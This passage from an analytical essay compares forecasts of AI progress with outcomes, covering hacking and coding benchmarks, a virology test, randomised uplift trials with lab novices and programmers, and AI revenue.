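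The size of the SWE-bench error depends on the highest possible score. Epoch AI cites estimates that between 5% and 10% of the problems are faulty. If the maximum were 95%, 1 − p in the formula would become 0.95 − p, and the overestimate would be 0.78. With a maximum of 90%, it would be 1.6, larger than the error on Cybench. Together, the models that Epoch AI had tried on SWE-bench had solved 87% of the problems, so the median forecaster expected a single model to do slightly better than all of them combined. Cybench doesn't have this problem, because each task was solved by at least one human team.

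The FrontierMath forecast was so accurate partly by luck. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before o3 and about 10 points too high after it. The early forecasters therefore expected about 11%, an error of about −1.7 in log-odds. That error is worse than the one on Cybench, and it is missing from the table only because the later forecasts were too high.

Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On Cybench, 70% of these ranges contained it, the lowest share for any of the five tests. FrontierMath was next at 76.5%, and the other three were at 86% or 87%. All the ranges for a test are checked against the same single result, so these shares are a poor measure of how well people judged their own uncertainty. They do show that most of these respondents thought a Cybench score of 82% was plausible.

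### Wrong starting scores

Part of the Cybench error came from the survey form, which listed the best existing score as 35%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Binksmith and colleagues did not know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%.

We can estimate how much this mattered. Going from 35% to the forecast of 62% is a gain of 1.11 in log-odds. If forecasters had expected the same gain from the correct starting score, they would have predicted 71%:

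ln(0.45 / 0.55) + 1.11 = 0.91, which is the log-odds of 71%

The wrong starting score accounts for about 0.4 of the error. The remaining 0.6, which is about the size of the error on OSWorld, came from forecasters expecting too little progress during 2025.

On SWE-bench, the starting score may have been too high. After the o3 announcement, the form showed 71.7%. Binksmith and colleagues later said they had excluded this score because o3 had five attempts at each problem and the rules allowed one. The best eligible score in December 2024 was 62%. Going from 71.7% to 88% is a gain of 1.06 in log-odds, and the same gain from 62% would give 82.5%, less than two points above the result.

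This calculation is too generous to forecasters who answered early or reasoned from the older figure of 55%, because they must have expected a bigger gain to end up near 88%. Still, misjudging what models could already do by about ten points is enough to explain most of the SWE-bench error and a good part of the Cybench error.

### A statistical forecast of the same tests

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published a forecast that used no human judgement about individual tests, and it was wrong in the same directions as the survey. They predicted scores in two steps. They began by fitting a straight line to the release dates and Chatbot Arena ratings of the best models. Chatbot Arena is a website where users choose the better of two models' answers, and its ratings work like those of chess players. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from a model's rating to its score on the test:

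z = c·t + d  
y = σ(e·z + f), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here t is the release date, z is the rating and y is the score as a fraction. The constants c, d, e and f come from past data. The function σ turns log-odds back into a fraction, so putting the first equation into the second gives

ln(y / (1 − y)) = e·c·t + (e·d + f)

The forecast therefore assumes that log-odds rise by the same amount every month. Almost every leading model has a rating, while many models have no score on a given test, so Pimpale and colleagues can use the ratings to estimate the speed of progress from more models.

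Pimpale and colleagues compared this method with five others on 38 models and six older tests of skills such as mathematics and reasoning. They divided the models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the next, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error for the best models, in points, calculated as a root mean square, which gives extra weight to large errors.

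| Intermediate step | Starting from training computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined score on other tests | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasts using a combined score were slightly more accurate, but Pimpale and colleagues chose the ratings because they were available for more of the leading models. Some of the forecasts looked only two months ahead, so a typical error of 9.5 points is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

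Their forecasts for January 2026 compare with the end-of-2025 results as follows:

| Test | Forecast | Result | Signed error (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 80.9% | +0.46 |
| Cybench | 66% | 82% | −0.85 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | −0.99 |

The first two forecasts assume strong elicitation. For RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues had only results that METR had obtained with little elicitation effort, so they warned that the forecast might be too low. It was too low by slightly more than the Cybench forecast was, although RE-Bench isn't a hazard test.

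Because the method assumes steady growth in log-odds, its errors can also be measured in time. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best Cybench score to rise from 66% in January 2026 to 90% in December, or about 0.14 log-odds a month. At that rate, models would have reached 82% about six months later than they did. The same calculation shows that their SWE-bench forecast was about three months too early. Both figures are rough because they rest on rounded dates. The survey's median forecaster expected slower progress on Cybench, 1.11 log-odds over the year, which would have put models at 82% about eleven months late. That error is still much smaller than the three-year error Hypermind's forecasters made on MATH.

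### Why was the Cybench forecast too low?

Epoch AI drew two tentative explanations from the written reasoning of a few dozen respondents. Some relied on a feeling that the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend. Many also thought developers would avoid publishing high scores, because a high score would attract scrutiny and might suggest that the model could carry out serious cyberattacks.

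Ignoring the trend can't explain much of the forecasters' error. The method used by Pimpale and colleagues only extends trends, and it predicted 66%. A forecaster who copied that prediction would have been only four points closer than the median forecast, and still 16 points too low.

The belief that developers would hide their scores is harder to assess. Someone who thought that models could solve 80% of the tasks, but that nobody would publish a score above 60%, should have answered 60%. If a developer then published 80%, that forecaster would have misjudged what companies would disclose, despite being right about the models. This kind of error is more likely with dangerous capabilities, since a company has no obvious reason to hide a good mathematics score. But nobody knows how many respondents lowered their forecasts for this reason, and the statistical method, which made no allowance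 for secrecy, missed in the same direction.

A more promising explanation is that developers had put far less work into raising Cybench scores than SWE-bench scores. Anthropic often puts SWE-bench first when it announces a model, and some people's jobs consist of raising scores on it. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that in January 2026 the best publicly known scaffolds would beat a simple one by 33 points on SWE-bench but by only 11 on Cybench. They thought the likely reason for the smaller gap was that few people had tried to improve performance on Cybench. Past SWE-bench scores reflect years of such improvements, many of which developers can make only once. Most of these improvements hadn't happened yet on Cybench, so a trend fitted to its scores leaves them out.

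This would explain why both the survey and the statistical forecast were too high on coding and too low on hacking. It also fits the low forecast for RE-Bench, another test on which testers had made little effort. If the explanation is right, the important difference between Cybench and SWE-bench was how much attention each had received, and forecasters would underestimate any neglected test, whether or not it measured something dangerous. Running 2024 models on Cybench with late-2025 scaffolds would be a good way to check this.

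Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves mostly to models from before o1, the first of OpenAI's models trained to reason at length, and they expected this to make their forecasts too low. It may have done so for Cybench and RE-Bench, but it can't explain the SWE-bench forecast, which was too high.

Staff of the AI Futures Project expected a high Cybench score and did well on that question compared with other forecasters. But Jonas Vollmer, who came tenth overall, did worst on SWE-bench, where he overestimated progress, and two of his colleagues overestimated progress on RE-Bench. They probably did well on Cybench because they expected fast progress everywhere, rather than because they knew more about hacking.

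Bettors on the same question also came closer. The prize version of Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* closed early, in February 2025, when the odds put the median between 75% and 85%. Only seven people had traded in it, so this is weak evidence that forecasters could have done better.

### How much can one hacking test show?

If forecasters were equally likely to do worst on any of the five tests, they would do worst on Cybench, the only hazard test, one time in five. That is too often for this result to establish that people forecast hazards worse than other capabilities. The 20-point error on Cybench also amounts to only about eight tasks.

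The survey gives better evidence against the stronger claim that hazard forecasts have the same bias as general forecasts, and to the same degree. Hacking contests and software engineering both depend on reading and writing code, yet the same group overestimated progress in one and underestimated it in the other during the same year. A general failure to appreciate how fast AI improves can't explain both errors, but a difference in starting scores or in developers' attention could.

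The respondents' worries about AI didn't lead them to exaggerate the cyber score either, which matters because people sometimes dismiss hazard forecasts as the product of a worried community. This is little evidence about biology forecasts, since none of the five tests covered biology. Errors on the survey's other questions, which didn't ask about test scores, may also have different causes.

### The survey for 2026

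In a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026, the organisers asked about benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion. Manifold has markets on matching questions. Their odds early in the year give some idea of what people expected, although the traders and the survey's respondents are different groups.

Most answers will stay open until the year ends. One question asks for the doubling time of METR's time horizon. As traders explain on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, the organisers will take the models that set a record during the preceding twelve months, fit a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons and calculate

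D = ln 2 / s

where s is the slope of the line. Using several models makes the answer less sensitive to one unusual measurement. The traders' median was between 3.5 and 4 months. On public opinion, the traders in Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* expected more Americans to see AI as harmful than as beneficial, by between 10 and 20 points, and the last YouGov poll of the year will decide.

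The uplift question may be hard to settle. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) assumes that AI assistance roughly doubles the speed of coding, but the average answer in an internal Anthropic survey in April was a fourfold speed-up.

Forecasters also predicted the best 2026 score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 tests into one scale. According to Planned Obsolescence, the best score was 154 at the start of 2026 and had recently been growing by 15.5 points a year. Ajeya Cotra's forecast of 169 for the end of the year almost exactly continues that trend. Traders in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* expected slightly faster growth, with a median between 170 and 175.

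The mathematics question is about FrontierMath Tier 4, a harder set of problems that Epoch AI added in 2025. In Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, traders' median forecast was between 60% and 70%, and they gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more. The highest score reported by 31 December decides the question. If Epoch AI releases an updated set of about the same difficulty, scores on that set will count instead.

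## Why did experts place a virology test result years too late?

While the AI 2025 survey was running, another group of forecasters made a much larger error on a question about biology. TIME reported that the Forecasting Research Institute polled 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. One question was when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected this to happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had matched such a team by April 2025.

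### What the test measures

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about what to do when an experiment with viruses goes wrong. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built it with 57 virologists. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) reports that many of the questions came from obscure practical problems in the virologists' own experiments. Many include a picture, and the makers tried to avoid questions that a web search would answer.

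In SecureBio's recommended format, each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must select all the correct ones and no others. A list of five statements allows 32 answers, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, which is far better than guessing in this format but would be worse than guessing on an ordinary four-option test. Ho and Berg report in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025) that o3 scored 43.8%.

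Those two averages come from different sets of questions, because o3 answered questions from every speciality. To make the comparison fairer, the test's makers scored the models on the same questions each expert had answered, none of which that expert had written or reviewed. o3 ranked at the 95th percentile of the virologists on that measure.

To meet the bar in the forecasters' question, a model had to do as well as the best of five teams, which is harder than matching a single virologist. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio made this comparison after the survey because the experts had said that a model this good would raise the risk of an epidemic several times over. The institute sometimes describes the bar as matching the best team and sometimes as outperforming it, but that difference can't explain an error of at least five years.

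### Did they misjudge the models or the speed of progress?

TIME took the error as a sign that respondents didn't understand how fast AI was improving. The results for older models suggest that this is only half the explanation:

| Model | Share of virologists it beat | Status when the survey closed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | Public |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67% | Public |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | Public |
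| o1 | 89% | Public |
| o3 | 95% | Announced, not yet released |

So anyone answering the survey could have used a model that did about as well as the median virologist, or o1, which beat about 89% of virologists. Neither had necessarily reached the best team's level. If five randomly chosen virologists each took the test alone, the chance that o1 would beat all five is about 0.89⁵, or 56%. A team should do better than its members do separately, so o1 may well have fallen short, though probably not by much.

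A rough calculation shows how a forecaster could get from there to a date after 2030. If virologists' scores follow a bell curve, GPT-4o stood 0.08 standard deviations above the median virologist, o1 1.23 and o3 1.64. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1 in December, so its models gained about 0.16 standard deviations a month. Taking o3's level as the bar, since o3 matched the best team,

months until the bar = (1.64 − level of today's best model) / monthly gain

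Now imagine a respondent who thinks the best model in January 2025 is at −1.5, which means it beats only about 7% of virologists. The table gives the forecast with that belief and with o1's true level, at the actual speed and at a quarter of it:

| Belief about the best model | Gain of 0.16 a month | Gain of 0.04 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Beats 89% of virologists (true of o1) | 3 months | 10 months |
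| Beats 7% of virologists | 20 months | 79 months |

A forecaster would predict a date after 2030 only by underestimating both how capable models already were and how fast they were improving. Either mistake alone adds less than two years to the forecast. The estimate of speed rests on two models from one company, so the exact months are unreliable, but the pattern would hold even if the numbers changed quite a lot. It also suggests that the mistake about current ability would have been easier to correct. If the institute had been able to tell this respondent how o1 ranked, the forecast would have dropped from six and a half years to ten months, even with the same pessimism about speed.

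The test's makers did not publish a result until April, so the institute could not have quoted one. According to TIME, respondents did not know that Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a co-author of the study, was already testing models for this capability. Respondents to the AI 2025 survey, who saw existing scores, were off by months rather than years.

Respondents also didn't yet know how well the best team would do. A respondent could have judged the models correctly but overrated the virologists, which would also have made the forecast too late. Someone who thought a top team would get 80% of the questions right would reasonably have expected a long wait before a model matched it. Nothing published about the survey shows how much of the error came from this mistake rather than the other two.

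Public biology tests offered some clues. Models mostly scored below experts on them in early 2023, but Ho and Berg show that models passed experts on most of these tests within about two years. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, o1 scored around 87%, compared with 60% for experts. But Ho and Berg compare many WMDP questions to a science quiz, so a virologist could reasonably doubt that the same models could troubleshoot a failed experiment. On BioLP-bench, a harder test of laboratory protocols, OpenAI's o4-mini still scored slightly below the expert average in April 2025, at 34% compared with 38%.

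The respondents' backgrounds may have mattered too. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers from biosecurity think tanks, and 78% had doctorates, most often in biology or medicine. The institute had invited the superforecasters for their record in geopolitical tournaments. These are good qualifications for judging how a virus might spread or whether a terrorist group might try to make one, but a poor guide to whether someone had recently tried using o1 to troubleshoot lab work. The superforecasters also expected the result in about 2030, so the problem was not confined to biologists.

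### Compared with Olympiad gold

The virology forecasts seem to have been late by a similar number of years to the forecasts for Mathematical Olympiad gold. AI systems won gold in July 2025, but in the 2022 tournament the median domain expert had expected this in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035. The virology forecasts were at least five years late, because a model had reached the bar by April 2025 and possibly earlier.

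The two groups of forecasters had to look ahead very different lengths of time. The tournament's superforecasters expected the Olympiad result to take about 13 years, and it took three. The virology respondents expected the test result to take about six years or more, and it came within months, if it hadn't happened already. The Olympiad forecasters had to anticipate models that nobody had built, while the virology respondents mostly needed to know about models they could already use.

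### The other capabilities

Most experts surveyed thought the thirteen AI capabilities they were asked about would probably arrive between 2030 and 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute says models have reached one of these, the virology result, and thinks they have probably reached another, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats. The institute's summary gives no results for the other eleven.

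The two milestones that models reached early are both written tests. Researchers can run a written test on a new model within days, so they can discover that these forecasts were too late sooner than they could for the others. The survey also asked when AI would enable 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus, which would take a long and expensive trial to check. Few novices in the mid-2025 laboratory trial completed even the set tasks, so there is little reason to think those forecasts were also too late. If models reach such capabilities in the mid-2030s, the experts will have been about right on them. It would be a mistake to assume that all thirteen forecasts were five years too late.

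### Does the test result make an epidemic five times as likely?

The experts estimated that the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a test in the first quarter of 2026. Because o3 had already matched the team, TIME reported that such pandemics could be five times as likely as a year earlier.

The test result shows that the condition came true. Whether the 1.5% was a good estimate is a separate matter. In symbols, where E is an epidemic and C is AI matching the team in time,

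P(E) = P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × (1 − P(C))

The survey asked for P(E) and P(E | C). Since P(E) must be at least P(E | C) × P(C), anyone who answered exactly 0.3% and 1.5% must have put P(C) at 20% or less. Those figures are medians, which need not fit together like one person's answers, but most respondents did expect C years later than it happened. To them, C meant that AI had improved much faster than they thought likely. Some of the extra risk may have come from other things they would expect in that case, such as AI systems that could plan an attack or design a virus. A respondent who learned that C was true because virologists score lower than expected, or because the models had been good all along, would have less reason to raise their estimate all the way to 1.5%.

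The experts also put the risk lower if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza (1.25%) than if a model did well on a written test, although the first is surely more dangerous. The difference is small and may be noise from a panel of 46, but it suggests that the experts had no settled view of how much risk each capability carries. They were surer of the remedy, since their median in the influenza case fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented people from getting around their safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

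Others estimated very different increases in risk from similar evidence. AI Frontiers argued that giving hundreds of millions of people access to these skills would raise the chance of a deliberate release by orders of magnitude, since only a few hundred virologists from top programmes have had them before. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) multiplied estimates of how many people have some training, what share of them could make a virus, how many would try, how many the authorities would stop, and how many attacks would spread. His estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or a very small group rose from 0.15% to 1.0%.

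The ranges around Righetti's two figures are wide and overlap (0.02% to 1.4% and 0.15% to 13%). More importantly, his higher figure applies if a randomised trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to synthesise influenza and a panel of experts also judges AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory, whatever a model scores on a test. Most of the added risk comes from graduates who couldn't make a virus before and now can. A VCT score of 43.8% doesn't directly estimate how many such people there are.

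The institute planned to ask the same experts again, to see whether they would raise their estimates as they had said. A different panel's forecasts give some idea of what might happen. Parry and colleagues report that most of that panel slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results of the novice trial. The forecasters also thought the risk would be only twice as high if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. The earlier panel had expected a fivefold increase from a test score, which is weaker evidence of danger than a trial result. The second panel may already have counted the models' virology scores in its baseline, so the two answers don't strictly conflict, but the second makes the fivefold figure look less reliable.

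### How much does a high score mean?

Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative about biological risk than the other two tests that AI companies most often report. Some questions in one of those, LAB-Bench, require the model to find errors inserted into published protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct version. The VCT tests practical knowledge that people rarely write down. Even so, Ho and Berg think that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a high score could indicate a lot of added risk or very little, because a written test leaves out so much of the work.

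Among other things, the test leaves out hands-on skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to arrange without attracting notice. Ho and Berg don't think either objection is decisive. Virologists discussing these risks don't treat manual skill as clearly more important than other obstacles, and quite a lot of people already have access to laboratories.

SecureBio itself has moved close to this view. When the VCT results came out, AI Frontiers called the test a reasonable proxy for useful virological ability. In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026), SecureBio's executive director and its director of AI, call it an open question how test scores translate into real risk, and they made answering it a priority for 2026. They weren't replying to Ho and Berg, but they concede the main point. SecureBio has also built tests in which AI agents carry out parts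 of the work. The agents used protein design software effectively but were inconsistent over a multi-step design process.

Newer VCT scores should be read with care because the test has changed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a 279-question version and leaves out the 172 questions that need images. Experts average 21.1% on the remaining 107, and the developer places its model Beam among the best performers. A score on those 107 questions isn't directly comparable with o3's 43.8%, so it would be a poor basis for estimating how fast models have improved since. The report also describes the test as a measure of knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

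A model's score also doesn't show whether an untrained person can use its answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested this on computer-based tasks and found that people with limited training in biology could perform at or above expert level with AI. That makes it harder to dismiss the VCT result as only skill at taking tests, though none of the tasks involved handling a live virus.

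## When the question was about practical effects, did forecasters still underestimate?

By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had matched a top team of virologists on a written test. That June, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, began a randomised trial of real laboratory work in Massachusetts. In the trial, 77 novices used o3 and other leading models, while 76 others did the same work with only the internet. The median forecaster overestimated the number of AI users who would succeed by a factor of about five.

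### Novices at the bench

The trial lasted eight weeks, with a four-hour session nearly every working day. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and that none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Staff gave them goals, safety training and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out how to do each task and which of the listed materials they needed.

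The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so a poor result can't be due to those filters. All participants took a four-hour course in using AI before they were randomly assigned to groups, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

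The main measure, which Active Site registered in advance, was completing three core tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a fall in success, no change or a doubling.

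AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% of people succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks, compared with 55% of the others. That difference was just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also finished the task about six days sooner, and it was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Active Site tracked across the trial.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted one statistical model to the results of the three core tasks and two others. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis, which is a reason to trust it less than the main comparison. But it uses far more information than the main comparison's nine successes, so it is probably the better guess at how much AI helped.

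The novices struggled to get useful help with assembling DNA. The models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, and a beginner may not notice these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a manual technique is easier to copy from a video than from a written description. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it grew more confident that it would have helped.

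### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group in the trial would complete the core tasks. The table gives their median answers, along with the success rates the trial's planners assumed when deciding how many people to recruit. The last column divides the rate with AI by the rate without it.

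| | Internet alone | Internet with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Every group overestimated both success rates, and so did the planners, who had consulted experts and run a pilot.

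Forecasting how many novices will succeed with AI requires judging how many would succeed without it and how much it would help. The superforecasters were nearly right about the novices without AI. They predicted that 8% of those with only the internet would succeed, which is about six of the 76, and five did. Their mistake was expecting AI to double the rate. The virologists expected far too many novices to succeed, but they expected AI to multiply the rate by 1.3, which is close to the 1.42 that Hong and colleagues estimated from all the tasks. Parry and colleagues rank the superforecasters as the most accurate, which is correct for the two percentages, but the virologists may have been closer on how much AI would help.

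I would not lean hard on that comparison, and neither should anyone choosing whom to consult about biology.

Only 17 virologists took part, and two medians may come from different people. An estimate that starts at 30% also can't be multiplied by as much as one that starts at 8%. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, although when Parry and colleagues randomly resampled the answers, the groups stayed in the same order more than three-quarters of the time.

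### Overrated novices or overrated AI?

The trial is strong evidence that the forecast success rate with AI was too high. If each AI user really had a chance p of finishing, the probability that four or fewer of the 77 would finish is

P(X ≤ 4) = Σ C(77, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁷⁷⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 4

If the median forecast of 27% had been right, about 21 people would have finished, and the probability of four or fewer finishing would have been about one in a million. If the superforecasters' forecast of 16% had been right, that probability would have been about one in 280.

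The evidence that forecasters overestimated AI's contribution is much weaker. Their median forecasts imply that AI multiplies the success rate by 2.25, which lies inside both intervals that Hong and colleagues report. The researchers calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The planners had aimed for 90%, but they assumed success rates that turned out to be far too high.

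A rough calculation divides the 22-point error between the two judgements. If forecasters had known the true rate without AI (6.6%) and kept their ratio (2.25), they would have predicted about 15%, removing 12 of the 22 points. More than half of the best-known overestimate in this field may therefore come from misjudging how hard laboratory work is for beginners, with or without AI.

The trial also did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project, all of which would make success harder. On the other hand, participants had only eight weeks and 2025 models. According to GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

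### After the results

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Despite the summary by Parry and colleagues, fewer than half (26) lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, while 30 kept theirs the same and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change is reasonable, since the question covered laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases, and a trial with novices is relevant to only some of the ways an outbreak could start.

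Forecasts of future trials changed much more. The panel had originally expected 27% of AI users to succeed with 2025 models. It now expected 7% to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. Half of the answers for 2026 fell between 6% and 7.5%, a narrow range given that one more successful participant would have raised the 2025 result by 1.3 points.

These new forecasts could easily turn out too low. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* shows that novices with AI already clearly outperform novices with only the internet on biology tasks done at a computer. If models get better at the steps where they gave novices wrong answers, such as choosing DNA sequences, completion rates could jump, because a single failed step prevents novices from finishing. Forecasters who overestimated at first and then tied their next forecast closely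 to a noisy result may now be underestimating.

### The same error among programmers

Forecasters made a similar mistake about a harmless use of AI. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects on which they had worked for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Becker and colleagues measured the effect as

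S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative S means that AI saves time.

| | Predicted or measured S |
|---|---|
| The programmers themselves | −24% |
| 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| 34 economists | −39% |
| Result | +19% |

Tasks took longer when programmers could use AI. The programmers' own forecasts came closest, but were still 43 percentage points too optimistic. The outside experts did worse, even though they had detailed information about the trial and were paid more for more accurate forecasts.

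The programmers knew their own work well. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 would be a perfect match. They were wrong about the effect of AI specifically, and after using it in the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Becker and colleagues think the setting explains part of the slowdown. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, the programmers already knew them well, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. In an earlier experiment, programmers using AI built a simple web server from scratch 56% faster. Experts who had such results in mind would expect AI to save time here too.

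People overestimate the effects of many things besides AI. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) compared forecasts of social science studies with the results and found that forecasters overestimated effects on average. Expertise in the field did not make them more accurate. The data cover 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, with results for 66 of the projects. The errors about novices and programmers could both be examples of this general habit, in which case neither is evidence of a special bias about dangerous capabilities.

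### Early, or simply wrong?

The programmers' forecast looks better if we measure its error by how early it was. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools. Ten programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for 47 new recruits was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The original forecast of 24% less time is well within the returning programmers' interval, so the forecast may have been less than a year early.

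METR doesn't trust these estimates much, and thinks the true saving was probably larger. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so those who expected the most from it tended not to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

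Asking people how much AI helps them avoids the recruitment problem, but the answers vary widely with the question. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI tripled their speed. When METR asked how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR prefers the questions about value because AI leads people to do quick tasks that they would otherwise not have thought worth doing.

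Respondents put the gain in value in March 2025 at 1.3 times, although METR was measuring a slowdown among its 16 programmers around that time. The two groups did different work, so both figures could be right, but there are signs that respondents exaggerated. Seven claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported smaller gains than any other group.

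The same forecast of AI's effect on programmers could thus be too high when measured against a trial and too low when measured against a survey. This matters for uplift forecasts generally, because surveys are cheap and trials take a long time.

### Revenue went the other way

Forecasters in the AI 2025 survey badly underestimated how much people would pay for AI. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue (roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the reported figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI calls this underestimate the most striking result of the survey, since the respondents probably expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else.

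Some of the error came from the survey form, which gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, a total that used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. By December, the correct total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to reach 3.4 times the figure on the form, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. In ratio terms, the outdated starting figure could account for about half of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold.

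Respondents might also have predicted total revenue for the year, which would be lower than annualised revenue in December. Epoch AI doubts that many did. Of the 33 people who explained their answers, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to revenue for the full year. The other 22 explanations were too vague to classify.

The error was modest when measured in time. If revenue grew at a steady rate during 2025, it passed $16 billion around the start of August, five months before the forecasters expected.

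The same respondents who forecast half of AI's actual revenue overestimated another practical effect, public concern, by a factor of three. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%, but the result was around 0.6%. Some respondents had expected job losses and worries about safety to push the figure above 5%.

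AI revenue can grow quickly while AI remains poor at many tasks, because customers can pay for it only where it helps them. A trial measures AI's effect on tasks that the researchers or participants chose in advance. Criminals, like customers, can choose where to use AI, so fraud and hacking might grow with AI as revenue did, even if AI adds little to a laboratory project whose hardest steps nobody can skip.

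### Attacks that did not happen

A few forecasts of actual harm have resolved. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), 67 people forecast whether such an attack would hit critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026. The final forecast was 4%, and no qualifying attack happened. The forecasters were a mix of RAND analysts and outsiders, according to the Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

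A fairly small disruption could be enough, such as a two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million. But the attack also had to make substantial use of AI, and a government, security firm or similar body had to link it to a state. Blocked attacks and pure espionage would not count. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80% to 90% of a spying campaign. A similar campaign during the forecast period would have shown considerable offensive ability, but the answer would still have been No.

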